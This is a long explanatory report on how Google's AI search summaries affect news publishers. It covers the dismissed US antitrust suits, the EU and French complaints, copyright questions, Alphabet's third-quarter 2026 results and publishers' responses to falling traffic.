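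The estimate could easily be off severalfold. "Billions" may mean far more than 2 billion, advertising rates are lower in much of the world, and Google shows fewer summaries in some countries. The calculation also leaves out subscriptions and AI Mode. Even so, $220 million is less than four times what Google agreed to pay Reddit, so compensating news publishers for their losses wouldn't be unthinkably expensive.

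Secrecy about fees makes it hard for publishers to negotiate payments that would replace their lost visits. The Washington Post and CNN are in the news pilot, and both have lost a large part of their search traffic. If their fees cover those losses, other publishers could cite that in their own negotiations, but they don't know what the fees are. The Financial Times belongs to SPUR, the standards coalition, but has made its own arrangement with Google.

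Accepting payments also gives Google more control over publishers' income. When Google sends visits, it decides how prominently to show a link, but readers choose whether to click, and the publisher earns money from advertisers and subscribers. When Google pays for content directly, it decides whether the content was useful, how much it was worth and whether to continue the two AI schemes, which are still pilots.

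Selling content to other AI companies would reduce publishers' dependence on Google, but that market seems to be weakening. One publishing executive told a Digiday event in London that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Pachal reports that Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who tracks newsrooms' use of AI, considers the market for deals with AI model makers effectively closed.

People Inc. has done better than most publishers. It blocks all but 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try to scrape its sites each day, and its licensing revenue is growing quickly. However, some of that revenue comes from outside AI, and few publishers own as many famous magazines.

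## Is Google's use of publishers' pages lawful?

American publishers have so far failed to show that Google's use of their pages breaks competition law. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, DC, dismissed one lawsuit in March 2026 and two more in September. The European Commission is still investigating, and French newspapers have a separate complaint pending before their national regulator.

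Publishers fighting Google's AI summaries have relied mostly on competition law, which limits what a company may do with its market power. Copyright law separately limits who may copy a piece of writing, so Google could win under one and lose under the other.

### The price of being listed

Publishers mainly argue that Google dominates search so thoroughly that it can demand free use of their pages in its AI summaries as a condition of listing them. The first newspapers to sue alleged that Google supplies 95% of the visits publishers get from search engines. Until the opt-out control became available in 2026, a newspaper that wanted to keep an article out of the summaries had to weaken or give up its place in the ordinary results. Publishers argue that they could bargain for better terms if several search engines of similar size competed for good pages.

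American lawyers have made this argument under several legal theories. The theories are easier to tell apart in a hypothetical case where a railway runs the only line out of a town and a mill needs to ship flour.

| Theory | What the railway does | What publishers say Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | Carries the flour only if the mill also rents a railway warehouse | Offers search only together with AI Overviews |
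| Coercive reciprocal dealing | Carries the flour only if the mill also supplies free flour for the dining cars | Sends search visitors only to sites that also supply pages for AI answers |
| Extending a monopoly | Uses its control of the line to take over the town's bakeries | Uses its power in search to take over online publishing |

In a tying case, a buyer has to take a second product to get the one it wants, while in reciprocal dealing the buyer has to give the seller something. To prove that a company is extending a monopoly into a second market, the plaintiff must show that the company already dominates that market or is dangerously close to doing so.

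Google denies all of this and describes its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms a publisher would prefer, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* reports that Google also argues that fewer clicks for publishers do not amount to coercion, tying or harm to competition. That last argument carries weight in American courts, which consider whether competition has suffered, not whether a particular business has lost trade.

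### The newspapers from Arkansas and Mississippi

Helena World Chronicle publishes two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi publishes 22. They sued Google in 2023 and wanted to represent every American publisher of online news that Google had indexed since November 2019. Mehta dismissed the case on 20 March 2026, before either side had gathered evidence, so he had to assume that the newspapers' factual claims were true and decide whether they amounted to a violation.

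Mehta's opinion in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al* (US District Court for the District of Columbia) begins with who may sue. A private company can bring an antitrust claim only for an injury in the market where competition has suffered. The newspapers said that market was general search, where people choose between search engines, but they had lost readers, profits and licence fees as publishers. Mehta treated them as suppliers to the search market, and American law generally doesn't let suppliers sue over weaker competition in the market they supply.

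The newspapers also described themselves as Google's customers, who supplied articles in exchange for visitors from search. Publishers have long seen the relationship as such a bargain, but Mehta found no commercial agreement. He wrote that Google crawls the web without paying for it, and that news sites "voluntarily make their data available in the hope" that people will click on their links.

The newspapers estimated Google's share of the online news market at 66% to show that it was taking over. They compared every American visit to Google and YouTube between March 2023 and March 2024, 767.8 billion in total, with visits to other sites. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The estimate included people watching old music videos but left out people reading the news in apps. It also didn't separate different kinds of Google search, though about 20% are commercial and nearly 12%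 come from people looking for a particular website.

The newspapers replied that Google was so far ahead that it would still dominate after a correction. Their own numbers make that doubtful. The other sites in their chart had about 395 billion visits. If all of those visits were for news, just over half of the visits to Google and YouTube would also have to be for news for Google to have a 50% share. Without Reddit and Facebook, the two largest of the other sites, the figure would still be about 38%. The newspapers had also conceded that the online news market was relatively easy to enter, which makes a monopoly there hard to sustain.

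The tying claim failed because the newspapers weren't buying two products. They said they had to supply articles in return for search traffic, which Mehta considered a single exchange, "coercive or not". Their lawyers then named AI Overviews as the second product. Mehta answered that AI Overviews are part of Search, since people don't shop separately for one kind of search result. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he reasoned, every other kind of result on the page might be one too.

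He thought that Google's Gemini chatbot might well be a separate product, but the newspapers were not buyers of that product either. A future plaintiff might argue that AI Mode, which has its own tab, is also a separate product, but would face the same difficulty.

Mehta also doubted that the arrangement shut out Google's competitors, because Bing and DuckDuckGo can collect the same articles. This is a serious obstacle to any claim about free content. A rival search engine loses nothing when Google uses a newspaper's page, even if the newspaper is harmed.

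The newspapers had also challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and the AI company DeepMind. Mehta ruled that they had sued 10 to 20 years too late.

### Chegg and Penske Media

Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in 2025 over traffic it said it had lost to AI Overviews. Penske Media Corporation (2025), which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, sued Google on 12 September 2025. Nilay Patel coined the term "Google Zero" at The Verge, which Abu-Fadel notes is also owned by Penske.

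These companies rely more on a claim of coercive reciprocal dealing. Penske argued in February 2026 that Google had broken the "fundamental fair exchange" the open web depended on, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026). After the March ruling, Chegg and Penske told the court that their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). They had some reason for hope, because Mehta had rejected the newspapers' tying claim partly for describing a reciprocal exchange, which is what Chegg and Penske alleged.

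Google's lawyers answered at a hearing that AI Overviews were a "product improvement", and that the old exchange of pages for traffic was only a "vague historical course of dealing". Search Engine Journal reported that Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' association Digital Content Next, attended and thought Mehta wasn't receptive to Google's view. The association's members have an interest in the outcome, and the ruling didn't match Kint's impression.

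On 30 September, Mehta dismissed both suits, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). He found that the companies had only an "expectation", not the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026).

The other federal claims also failed. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't shown that Google was tying separate products together. Their definition of the market they accused Google of trying to monopolise was also too vague. Google had called Penske's definition "massively overbroad and implausible", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search*.

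Mehta did not deny that publishers were suffering. In *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, Montti (2026) describes a gap between concerns about abuse of monopoly power and what federal law covers.

The requirement of an agreement is the most contestable part of the ruling. A company with enough power can announce its conditions without negotiating and wait for everyone to comply, so a rule that requires an agreement may miss the strongest cases of coercion. Publishers could argue that they accepted Google's condition each day they let Googlebot crawl their sites. But if leaving a crawler unblocked creates a contract, millions of website owners have contracts with the operators of crawlers they've never heard of, and it would be hard to say what either side had promised.

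### What can still go to court

Mehta did not decide Chegg's and Penske's state-law claims, according to 久遠. When a federal judge leaves such claims undecided, the plaintiff can usually take them to a state court. Penske's claims include unjust enrichment, the idea that Google has profited unfairly from Penske's articles and should repay what it gained.

That claim would face at least two objections. Google argues that unjust enrichment requires fraud, coercion or a mistaken transfer, and that Penske has shown none of them. A federal judge in New York also dismissed a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, holding that federal copyright law overrides it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). A state court would not have to follow that decision, but Google would cite it.

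The federal claims could go to the appeals court in Washington. The order against the Arkansas and Mississippi newspapers was final, so they could appeal immediately. Parties to a private federal lawsuit normally have 30 days after a final judgment to file a notice of appeal. No appeal by Chegg or Penske appears to have been reported.

The worldwide opt-out control makes a new case harder in one respect, because publishers can no longer say that Google requires them to accept AI summaries in order to get an ordinary listing. They could still seek damages for the period from the American launch of AI Overviews until the control became available to them.

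### What Google's earlier defeats are worth to publishers

Mehta is also the judge who ruled against Google in the American government's search case in August 2024. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, repeats his finding: "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions to make it their default search engine, which kept rivals from growing.

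The ruling found that Google has a monopoly in general search and protected it illegally, but it didn't establish that Google treated publishers illegally. The case was about how Google reached people who search, and it did not address the news market, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google*. Publishers who rely on the ruling still have to connect their losses to a breach of the law. The newspapers couldn't do that. According to Campbell's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* (2026), Chegg and Penske failed to make a compelling case that Google was using its search monopoly as leverage.

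The remedies also did little to help publishers, who got neither payment nor a way out of the AI summaries. In September 2025, Mehta decided against the most severe measures because AI chatbots had begun to threaten Google's search business. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

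Both sides have appealed. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is dated 21 October, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. If Google wins, publishers will lose the finding they have been relying on.

USA Today Co. is also suing Google, but over the technology that sells advertisements on publishers' pages. Under its old name, Gannett, it is a plaintiff in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (2025). In the government's parallel case, a tying claim succeeded. Google had denied publishers the main features of its advertising exchange unless they also used its software for managing ad space, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*. Those publishers were customers for two distinct products, the element missing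 from the cases about AI Overviews. A victory for USA Today Co. in New York would not decide whether Google may summarise its articles.

### The investigation in Brussels

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, opened its investigation of Google's AI features in December 2025. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, including by imposing unfair trading conditions. The Commission doesn't need to find an agreement between Google and publishers, and it can act against a dominant company that exploits the businesses depending on it even if no rival has been harmed. Claims that failed in Washington could therefore succeed in Brussels on the same facts, although the Commission would still have to prove that Google's terms were unfair or harmed competition.

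Five French organisations announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, identifies them:

- CPA, a collective of digital marketing businesses
- FNPS, the federation of the specialist press
- GESTE, which represents publishers of online content and services
- SEPM, the magazine publishers' union, with 80 member companies and 220 online titles
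- SPIIL, the union of independent online news publishers

The groups described themselves as the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to come before the European competition authority. Their public statement gives no traffic figures and cites no treaty article, and they have not published the complaint. Article 102 is the likely legal basis, since the groups accuse Google of exploiting publishers' dependence on its search engine. They have gathered evidence from French sites since the July launch in France, and the Commission can use it in its ongoing investigation.

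The groups complain that publishers have no "effective control" over the use of their content. By October Google could point to its opt-out control, so the complaint depends largely on whether that control is effective. The Commission had already asked publishers about this in a questionnaire with replies due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). It asked whether they planned to use the control and which commercial factors would influence them, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

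The questions about commercial factors are well chosen because a publisher that opts out alone may lose visits. If publishers tell the Commission that they can't afford to use the control, Google will have trouble presenting it as a complete solution. *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition-law blog, rejects the opt-out as a remedy altogether.

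The Commission does not appear to have issued formal charges, which would be the next major step. The investigation could end in binding changes to Google's behaviour or a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. EU competition cases often take years. Britain's regulator moved faster because it ordered an opt-out under a law that lets it set rules for a powerful company without first proving an abuse.

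### The French newspapers and Google's old promises

Another group, an alliance of nearly 300 newspapers called APIG, complained to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in August 2026. APIG wants the authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews. Google had launched the summaries in France less than three weeks before Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported the complaint. In *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, Stanciuc (2026) compares the request to a July ruling against Meta.

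In 2019 France became the first EU country to write Article 15 into national law, as a "related right" that entitles press publishers to payment when online services reuse their articles. Google at first declined to pay for snippets. The French authority ordered it to negotiate with publishers, and in 2021 fined it €500 million for not doing so in good faith.

In 2022 Google made commitments, which the authority made binding. Google promised to negotiate in good faith, to make payment offers based on transparent and objective criteria, and to give publishers the information they needed to judge those offers. In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of these promises. Among other things, Google had used press articles to train its Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, without telling the publishers.

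This history gives APIG an advantage that Chegg and Penske lacked. If the commitments cover AI summaries, the newspapers need only show that Google broke its promises, rather than prove a new abuse. They also wouldn't have to prove that the summaries caused the one-third loss of traffic that French publishers have claimed, because the related right depends on the use of their articles.

But the authority has never settled whether the right extends to AI, and it left the question open when it punished Google in 2024 for keeping publishers uninformed. The right doesn't cover links or very short extracts, and Google can argue that a summary in new words reuses facts, not protected text. Google's European payment scheme, Extended News Previews, complicates this defence because it also covers AI features. Google can say that the scheme gives participating French publishers what the law requires,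 but that would make it harder to argue that AI features fall outside the law.

### Copyright, facts and sentences

Copyright protects the way a reporter has written a story, but not the facts in it. Anyone may explain why egg prices rose, even if only one newspaper did the work to find out. An AI summary that conveys the findings in different words may therefore give readers most of the article's value without the summary's text infringing copyright.

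Google also copies pages before it generates any text, to build its index, train its models and ground its answers. In the United States, the defence for such copying is fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Google made fair use of millions of books when it scanned them and showed snippets in search results. The court stressed that the snippets were too limited to replace the books. Publishers can answer that an AI summary often replaces a visit to their page, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives them evidence. Google's best reply is that readers lose interest in the article because they have learned the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The case could depend on how much of the lost traffic a court attributes to those facts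 and how much to the copying of publishers' wording.

Recent rulings have been mixed at best for copyright owners. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the AI company Anthropic had not broken the law by training its Claude chatbot on copyrighted books. Soon afterwards, a group of authors lost a case against Meta because the judge rejected their arguments. Both rulings concerned training on books, so they don't settle whether a search engine may retrieve and summarise current news. The Columbia Journalism Review presents Penske's antitrust suit as an attempt at a new approach after those defeats.

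The Ziff Davis case against OpenAI also weakened the legal force of robots.txt. American law forbids people to bypass technical barriers, such as encryption, that protect copyrighted work. The judge held that robots.txt, which instructs crawlers not to scrape a site, is not such a barrier. A company whose crawler ignores the instruction may still infringe copyright by copying the articles, but a publisher can't win merely by showing that the crawler ignored it.

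EU law offers some support for Google's position that it may train on public pages unless their owners opt out. A 2019 directive allows companies to copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. Lawyers disagree about how far this exception covers models that generate text, and it doesn't determine what Google may display.

Copyright and competition law also offer publishers different remedies. In a copyright case, a court could award damages for the articles Google copied and forbid further copying, but Google could comply with the ban by removing those articles from its AI systems and summarising other publishers' articles instead. A competition authority can set the terms on which Google deals with all publishers, including those whose articles Google could easily replace.

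## Do AI summaries hurt Google's own business?

AI summaries have probably slowed Google's growth, but its search business is still getting bigger. Search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 17% in the second. Google told investors that it earns less from searches in AI Mode than from ordinary ones, and that this was one reason for the slowdown. The next day Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, although investors were also worried about the company's spending on AI.

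### The results of 28 October

Alphabet published its results after the stock market closed on 28 October. The main figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The figures for YouTube and for advertising on other companies' sites come from the Associated Press and Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026).

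| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $127.6 billion | +25% |
| Google Search and other | $63.35 billion | +12% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.2 billion | +9% |
| Advertising on other companies' sites and apps | $7.45 billion | +1.4% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | +103% |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | +30% |
| Net income | $26.5 billion | −24% |

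Alphabet's revenue was only 0.3% below analysts' forecasts, but its earnings were $2.12 per share against an expected figure of about $3.01. Huamani (2026) reports in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies, which took 55 cents off earnings per share. That loss, which is unrelated to search, accounts for about 60% of the earnings miss if analysts hadn't allowed for it. Such investments had gained $10.7 billion a year earlier, which is why net income fell while operating income rose.

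Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited AI, but he gave no figure. Kanchwala writes in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that searches in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. On the evening Pichai spoke, investors also learned that search revenue was growing more slowly. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that in a market worried about AI, investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

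### Why AI Mode earns less

Google makes most of its search revenue when people click on advertisements. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that "lower monetization" in AI Mode, meaning less advertising revenue from a given amount of searching, had held back growth. He also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). He didn't say how much less AI Mode earns, or how much of the slowdown it caused.

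The questions people ask in AI Mode may be part of the reason. Schindler said that many of them are "upper funnel", a sales term for people who are still far from buying. Somebody who asks what kind of lawnmower suits a small, sloping garden may not buy one for weeks, so shops will pay less for that click than for one from somebody who searches for a particular mower and may buy it today. Google also hadn't finished introducing ads in AI Mode worldwide, and AI Mode searches in countries without them presumably earned nothing.

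Alphabet's quarterly filing to American regulators partly supports Schindler's explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8% from a year earlier and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Compounded, these increases come to 12.3%, which matches the growth in search revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and the price per click rose 4%, so clicks must have risen 12% or 13% in the first half.

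The slowdown therefore came from the number of clicks, while prices kept rising at about the same rate. Exchange rates can't explain it, because they change the dollar value of foreign clicks, not the number of clicks. Caution among advertisers is a better explanation, since companies that cut their budgets buy fewer clicks, but they usually bid less too, which would have slowed the rise in prices. A fall in advertising clicks per search, which Schindler's account of AI Mode implies, fits the figures better. The figures are only a rough guide, because they also include clicks on advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store.

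Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) argues that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the search revenue slowdown are temporary. The exception is presumably AI Mode, since exchange rates and advertising budgets go up and down.

### Revenue per search

Google does not disclose how much searches have grown, so the damage is hard to measure. If searches rose 20%, a hundred searches that earned $100 a year ago would have become 120 searches earning $112, or about 93 cents each, a drop of about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

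| Growth in searches | Change in ad clicks per search | Change in revenue per search |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | None |
| 15% | −6% | −3% |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |
| 25% | −14% | −10% |

If searches grew by less than 12%, Google earned more per search than the year before. Growth below 12% would be consistent with Pichai's remark about the fastest growth in five years.

Query growth may also partly reflect follow-up questions in AI Mode. A reader who once typed "why are egg prices going up" and opened two articles might now ask AI Mode the same question, then "when will they come down?" and then "are duck eggs cheaper?" If Google counts each question as a query, it will count three instead of one, and revenue per query will fall even if Google earns as much from that reader as before.

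### Extra searches and replacements

Google can earn more in total even if it earns less per search on average. A search that earns little still adds revenue if it would not otherwise have taken place, and reduces revenue only if it replaces one that would have earned more. Schindler told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning they add to ordinary searches.

In a hypothetical example, Google earns 10 cents from an ordinary search and 6 cents from one in AI Mode. It gains 6 cents from each AI Mode search that would not otherwise have happened and loses 4 cents on each one that replaces an ordinary search.

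| Extra searches per 100 in AI Mode | Revenue from extra searches | Revenue lost on the others | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $4.80 | $0.80 | +$4.00 |
| 60 | $3.60 | $1.60 | +$2.00 |
| 40 | $2.40 | $2.40 | None |
| 20 | $1.20 | $3.20 | −$2.00 |

If AI Mode earns 40% less per search than ordinary search, Google breaks even when 40% of AI Mode searches are extra ones that don't replace ordinary searches. The break-even share rises to 70% if AI Mode earns 70% less. If Schindler is right that most AI Mode searches are extra, AI Mode adds to Google's revenue as long as each one earns at least half as much as an ordinary search.

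Schindler also gave AI Mode as a reason for slower growth, which is odd because extra searches can't reduce revenue, however little they earn. He may only have meant that revenue hadn't kept up with the number of searches. Or most AI Mode searches may be extra, but the minority that replaced ordinary ones were unusually valuable, such as questions about what to buy. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*, reads Google's executives as admitting that growth in AI search is costing the company money. Schindler isn't reported to have said that, and Google hasn't released the figures needed to check it.

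Google also gains a search when someone asks AI Mode a question they would otherwise have taken to ChatGPT. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, made this argument in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026), saying that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" but had to, because otherwise somebody else would. By his reasoning, Google with AI Mode should be compared with a Google that kept its old results page and lost users to chatbots, which might earn more per search but from far fewer searches.

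### The worst day for the shares

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October, erasing $482 billion of its market value, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). The previous record was a fall of 11.6% in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. In dollars, it was the second-largest one-day loss in Wall Street's history, after Nvidia's $593 billion in January 2025, according to the Financial Times, cited in *'최악의 하루' 구글 알파벳, 하루 새 시총 670조원 증발… 주가 13% 폭락* (서, 2026).

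Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, and the index would have risen too without Alphabet, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). But technology shares fell because the results had renewed doubts about investing in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026).

The slowdown in search revenue was small compared with the fall in Alphabet's market value. If search revenue had grown 17% again, Alphabet would have taken in about $2.8 billion more in the quarter, or $11 billion over a year. Its market value fell by more than 40 times that. Investors must have lowered their expectations for many years of search revenue, or worried about something else as well.

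Spending was the other main worry. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, attributes the fall to doubts about Alphabet's enormous spending on AI. The company put $51.4 billion into data centres and other long-term assets in the quarter, more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, while analysts had expected about $2.7 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said that spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, and the quarterly filing lists $924 billion in purchase commitments.

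Unlike Alphabet's shares, Microsoft's barely moved that day. Microsoft was also spending heavily on AI, but the $45.2 billion it spent in the quarter was about $5 billion less than analysts had expected. This contrast suggests that cash mattered a great deal to investors. But Microsoft also depends far less on search advertising and had less to lose if AI answers reduce it, so the comparison can't separate investors' concerns about cash from their concerns about search.

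The two worries also make each other worse. Search pays for much of what Alphabet builds, so a slowdown there is more alarming when the company is already spending more cash than it brings in. *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America valued the search business at about 10 times its yearly earnings after the results, compared with 18.7 times for the average company in the S&P 500. A buyer at that price would earn the money back in about ten years if profits stayed level. Investors usually pay so little only for a business they expect to stagnate or shrink.

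### Has "Google Zero" reached Google?

After two years of worrying about "Google Zero", publishers might understandably take some satisfaction in the argument that AI answers also hurt Google, because they keep people from clicking on advertisements as well as articles.

Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, argues most bluntly that AI summaries hurt Google's business, because people who get an answer at the top of the page have no need to scroll down to the links and the ads among them. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told The New York Times that Google was trying to turn the best business in the world into one without the same advantages. Parmy Olson had given a similar warning in June, writing in Bloomberg's *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026) that Google had partly dismantled the link-clicking business that had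 made it rich.

Publishers and Google both used to earn money from clicks on search results, but Google has lost much less. When a reader stops at an AI summary, the newspaper loses a visit, while the reader stays on Google's page. Google can show her an advertisement beside the answer, and another if she asks a follow-up question.

Chartbeat's publishers lost 40% of their visits from Google Search in a year. If searches grew by 20%, Google's revenue per search fell about 7%, but the extra searches more than made up for the drop. In the third quarter, digital advertising revenue fell at both USA Today Co. and People Inc., while Google's search revenue rose by about $6.8 billion.

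Google and publishers are also exposed on different searches. Few advertisers compete to appear beside a question about egg prices, so Google loses little when nobody clicks, while a newspaper loses a visit. Google's risk lies in shopping searches, where it earns far more. AI answers spread quickly through those searches in 2026. When a summary recommends a lawnmower, Google could lose a valuable click on an advertisement, and the magazine that tested the mower could lose a visit.

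Publishers' losses hurt Google directly in one way. Google also places advertisements on other companies' sites and apps and shares the revenue with them, so it can show fewer advertisements when fewer people visit those sites. It showed 14% fewer in the third quarter than a year earlier, Rijo reports. Revenue from websites shrank while revenue from apps grew. AI summaries are only one possible cause. Google can afford the loss, because the price of each advertisement shown rose 14% and this whole business brings in about an eighth as much as search.

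Landymore also notes that search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Its share fell because Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, doubled its revenue. If Cloud's revenue had stayed level, search's share would have risen from about 55% to 57%.

Google's equivalent of Google Zero would be people no longer searching there. That looks further off than Google Zero does for most publishers, because Google searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Tom Davenport, a Babson College professor who studies AI, told Marketplace that the fall in Google's shares was an overreaction. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing like Google's $63 billion of quarterly search revenue to draw on if they overspend on data centres.

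### What advertisers are doing

Google's customers also noticed the changes. The New York Times interviewed several for an article on 19 November, which Landymore summarises. Valerie Schlosser of the marketing agency VML said she was seeing "arguably the biggest change in searcher behavior". Marshall Evans, who helps small businesses advertise on Google, said that AI now takes up a large part of the results page. In a year, he had cut one client's monthly spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to the streaming service Tubi and to Reddit.

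The 75% cut is large, but it concerns a single client. Across all of Google's advertisers, both clicks and prices rose in the third quarter, so others must have spent more. Landymore's statement that fewer people are clicking on advertisements is wrong for the total, although clicks per search may well have fallen. The mix of advertisers could also have changed without the average showing it. If AI answers push some advertisements down the page, large companies can bid more for the remaining places, and a local plumber with $2,000 a month to spend may give up. Google's revenue would then keep growing, at least until the large companies also found better uses for their money.

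Companies may also try to get into the answers without paying Google. Olson gives the example of a climbing shoe maker. AI models draw on articles, customer reviews and forums when they recommend a product, so the company has reason to get people talking about its shoes in those places. If that works, it has less need to buy ads. Companies have always tried to rank well in search results for free, but a summary may name only two or three products, and a reader who trusts it may not look any further.

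At an advertising technology conference in London, several people told Olson they were used to adapting to changes at Google and Facebook, but that this time the basis of their business was changing. Some expected the global online advertising market to shrink over the next few years.

### Advertisements inside the answers

Google is responding by putting ads in its AI answers. In May it announced "conversational discovery ads", which appear inside an answer and may include a chat agent to answer customers' questions. Someone could learn all about a pair of climbing shoes without visiting the maker's website. According to Abu-Fadel, in the autumn Google was also introducing multi-turn ads, which can appear during a longer conversation, in the United States.

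These formats suit AI Mode better than a list of sponsored links would. Someone who describes her garden, budget and bad back over four questions tells Google more about the lawnmower she needs than a single search would. Advertisers might pay a lot to reach her at that point, but they would have to trust Google's chat agent to represent them, and readers would have to trust answers that include paid placements. OpenAI has promised to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers, so people who dislike ads in answers could use ChatGPT instead.

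Google expects revenue to catch up. Schindler said that AI Mode's additional searches would create "more monetization opportunities over time", and Google can point to formats, such as AI Overviews, that earned well after a doubtful start. In 2025 he told investors that AI Overviews were earning at about the same rate as ordinary search. But AI Overviews may not be a good guide to AI Mode, because Google can keep its usual ads above and below an AI Overview, while in AI Mode it has to find new places for them.

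The move to smartphones is a closer parallel. At first, advertisers paid less for clicks on small screens, which also worried investors. In the third quarter of 2012, clicks on Google's advertisements rose 33% from a year earlier, while the average price per click fell 15%. Together these changes would have raised revenue from clicks by about 13%, close to the 12% growth of 2026. Google's advertising business kept growing for many years afterward.

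But in 2012 people were clicking on far more advertisements, and Google's problem was persuading advertisers that the clicks were worth paying for. In 2026 prices are still rising while the growth in clicks is slowing. The slowdown may be harder for Google to fix, because it has to get people to click on something when they already have their answer.

Olson cites Eric Sheridan, a Goldman Sachs analyst who expects Alphabet's AI infrastructure to keep the company growing even if AI hurts its old search business. That would be good for shareholders, but publishers would be dealing with a company that needed the open web's advertising less than before.

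There is little sign that disappointing revenue will make Google retreat from AI answers. Some news sites reported that Google was testing the removal of its AI Mode button, but Rijo traced the story to a single post on 30 October by a user who said the button had disappeared from his search bar. The user still had AI Mode on his other machines, and Search Engine Roundtable couldn't reproduce the change. That same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries.

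## How are publishers preparing for less Google traffic?

Publishers are trying to earn more from the readers they still have and to find income that doesn't depend on visits to their sites. This has worked best for large companies that already had subscribers or famous magazines. Small sites that rely on advertising have lost the largest share of their search traffic and have the least money to spend on replacing it.

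### Lost traffic and lost revenue

Revenue has usually fallen much less than traffic. The table compares three publishers' results for the third quarter of 2026 with those of a year earlier.

| Company | Audience | Digital advertising revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Google referrals −37% | −7.7% | −5.6% |
| People Inc. | Visits to core sites −26% | −8% | −5% |
| USA Today Co. | Monthly visitors −14% | −13.9% | −7.4% |

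The companies measure their audiences differently, so the table can't show which lost the most readers. The Ziff Davis advertising figure also includes performance marketing, which advertisers pay for by result.

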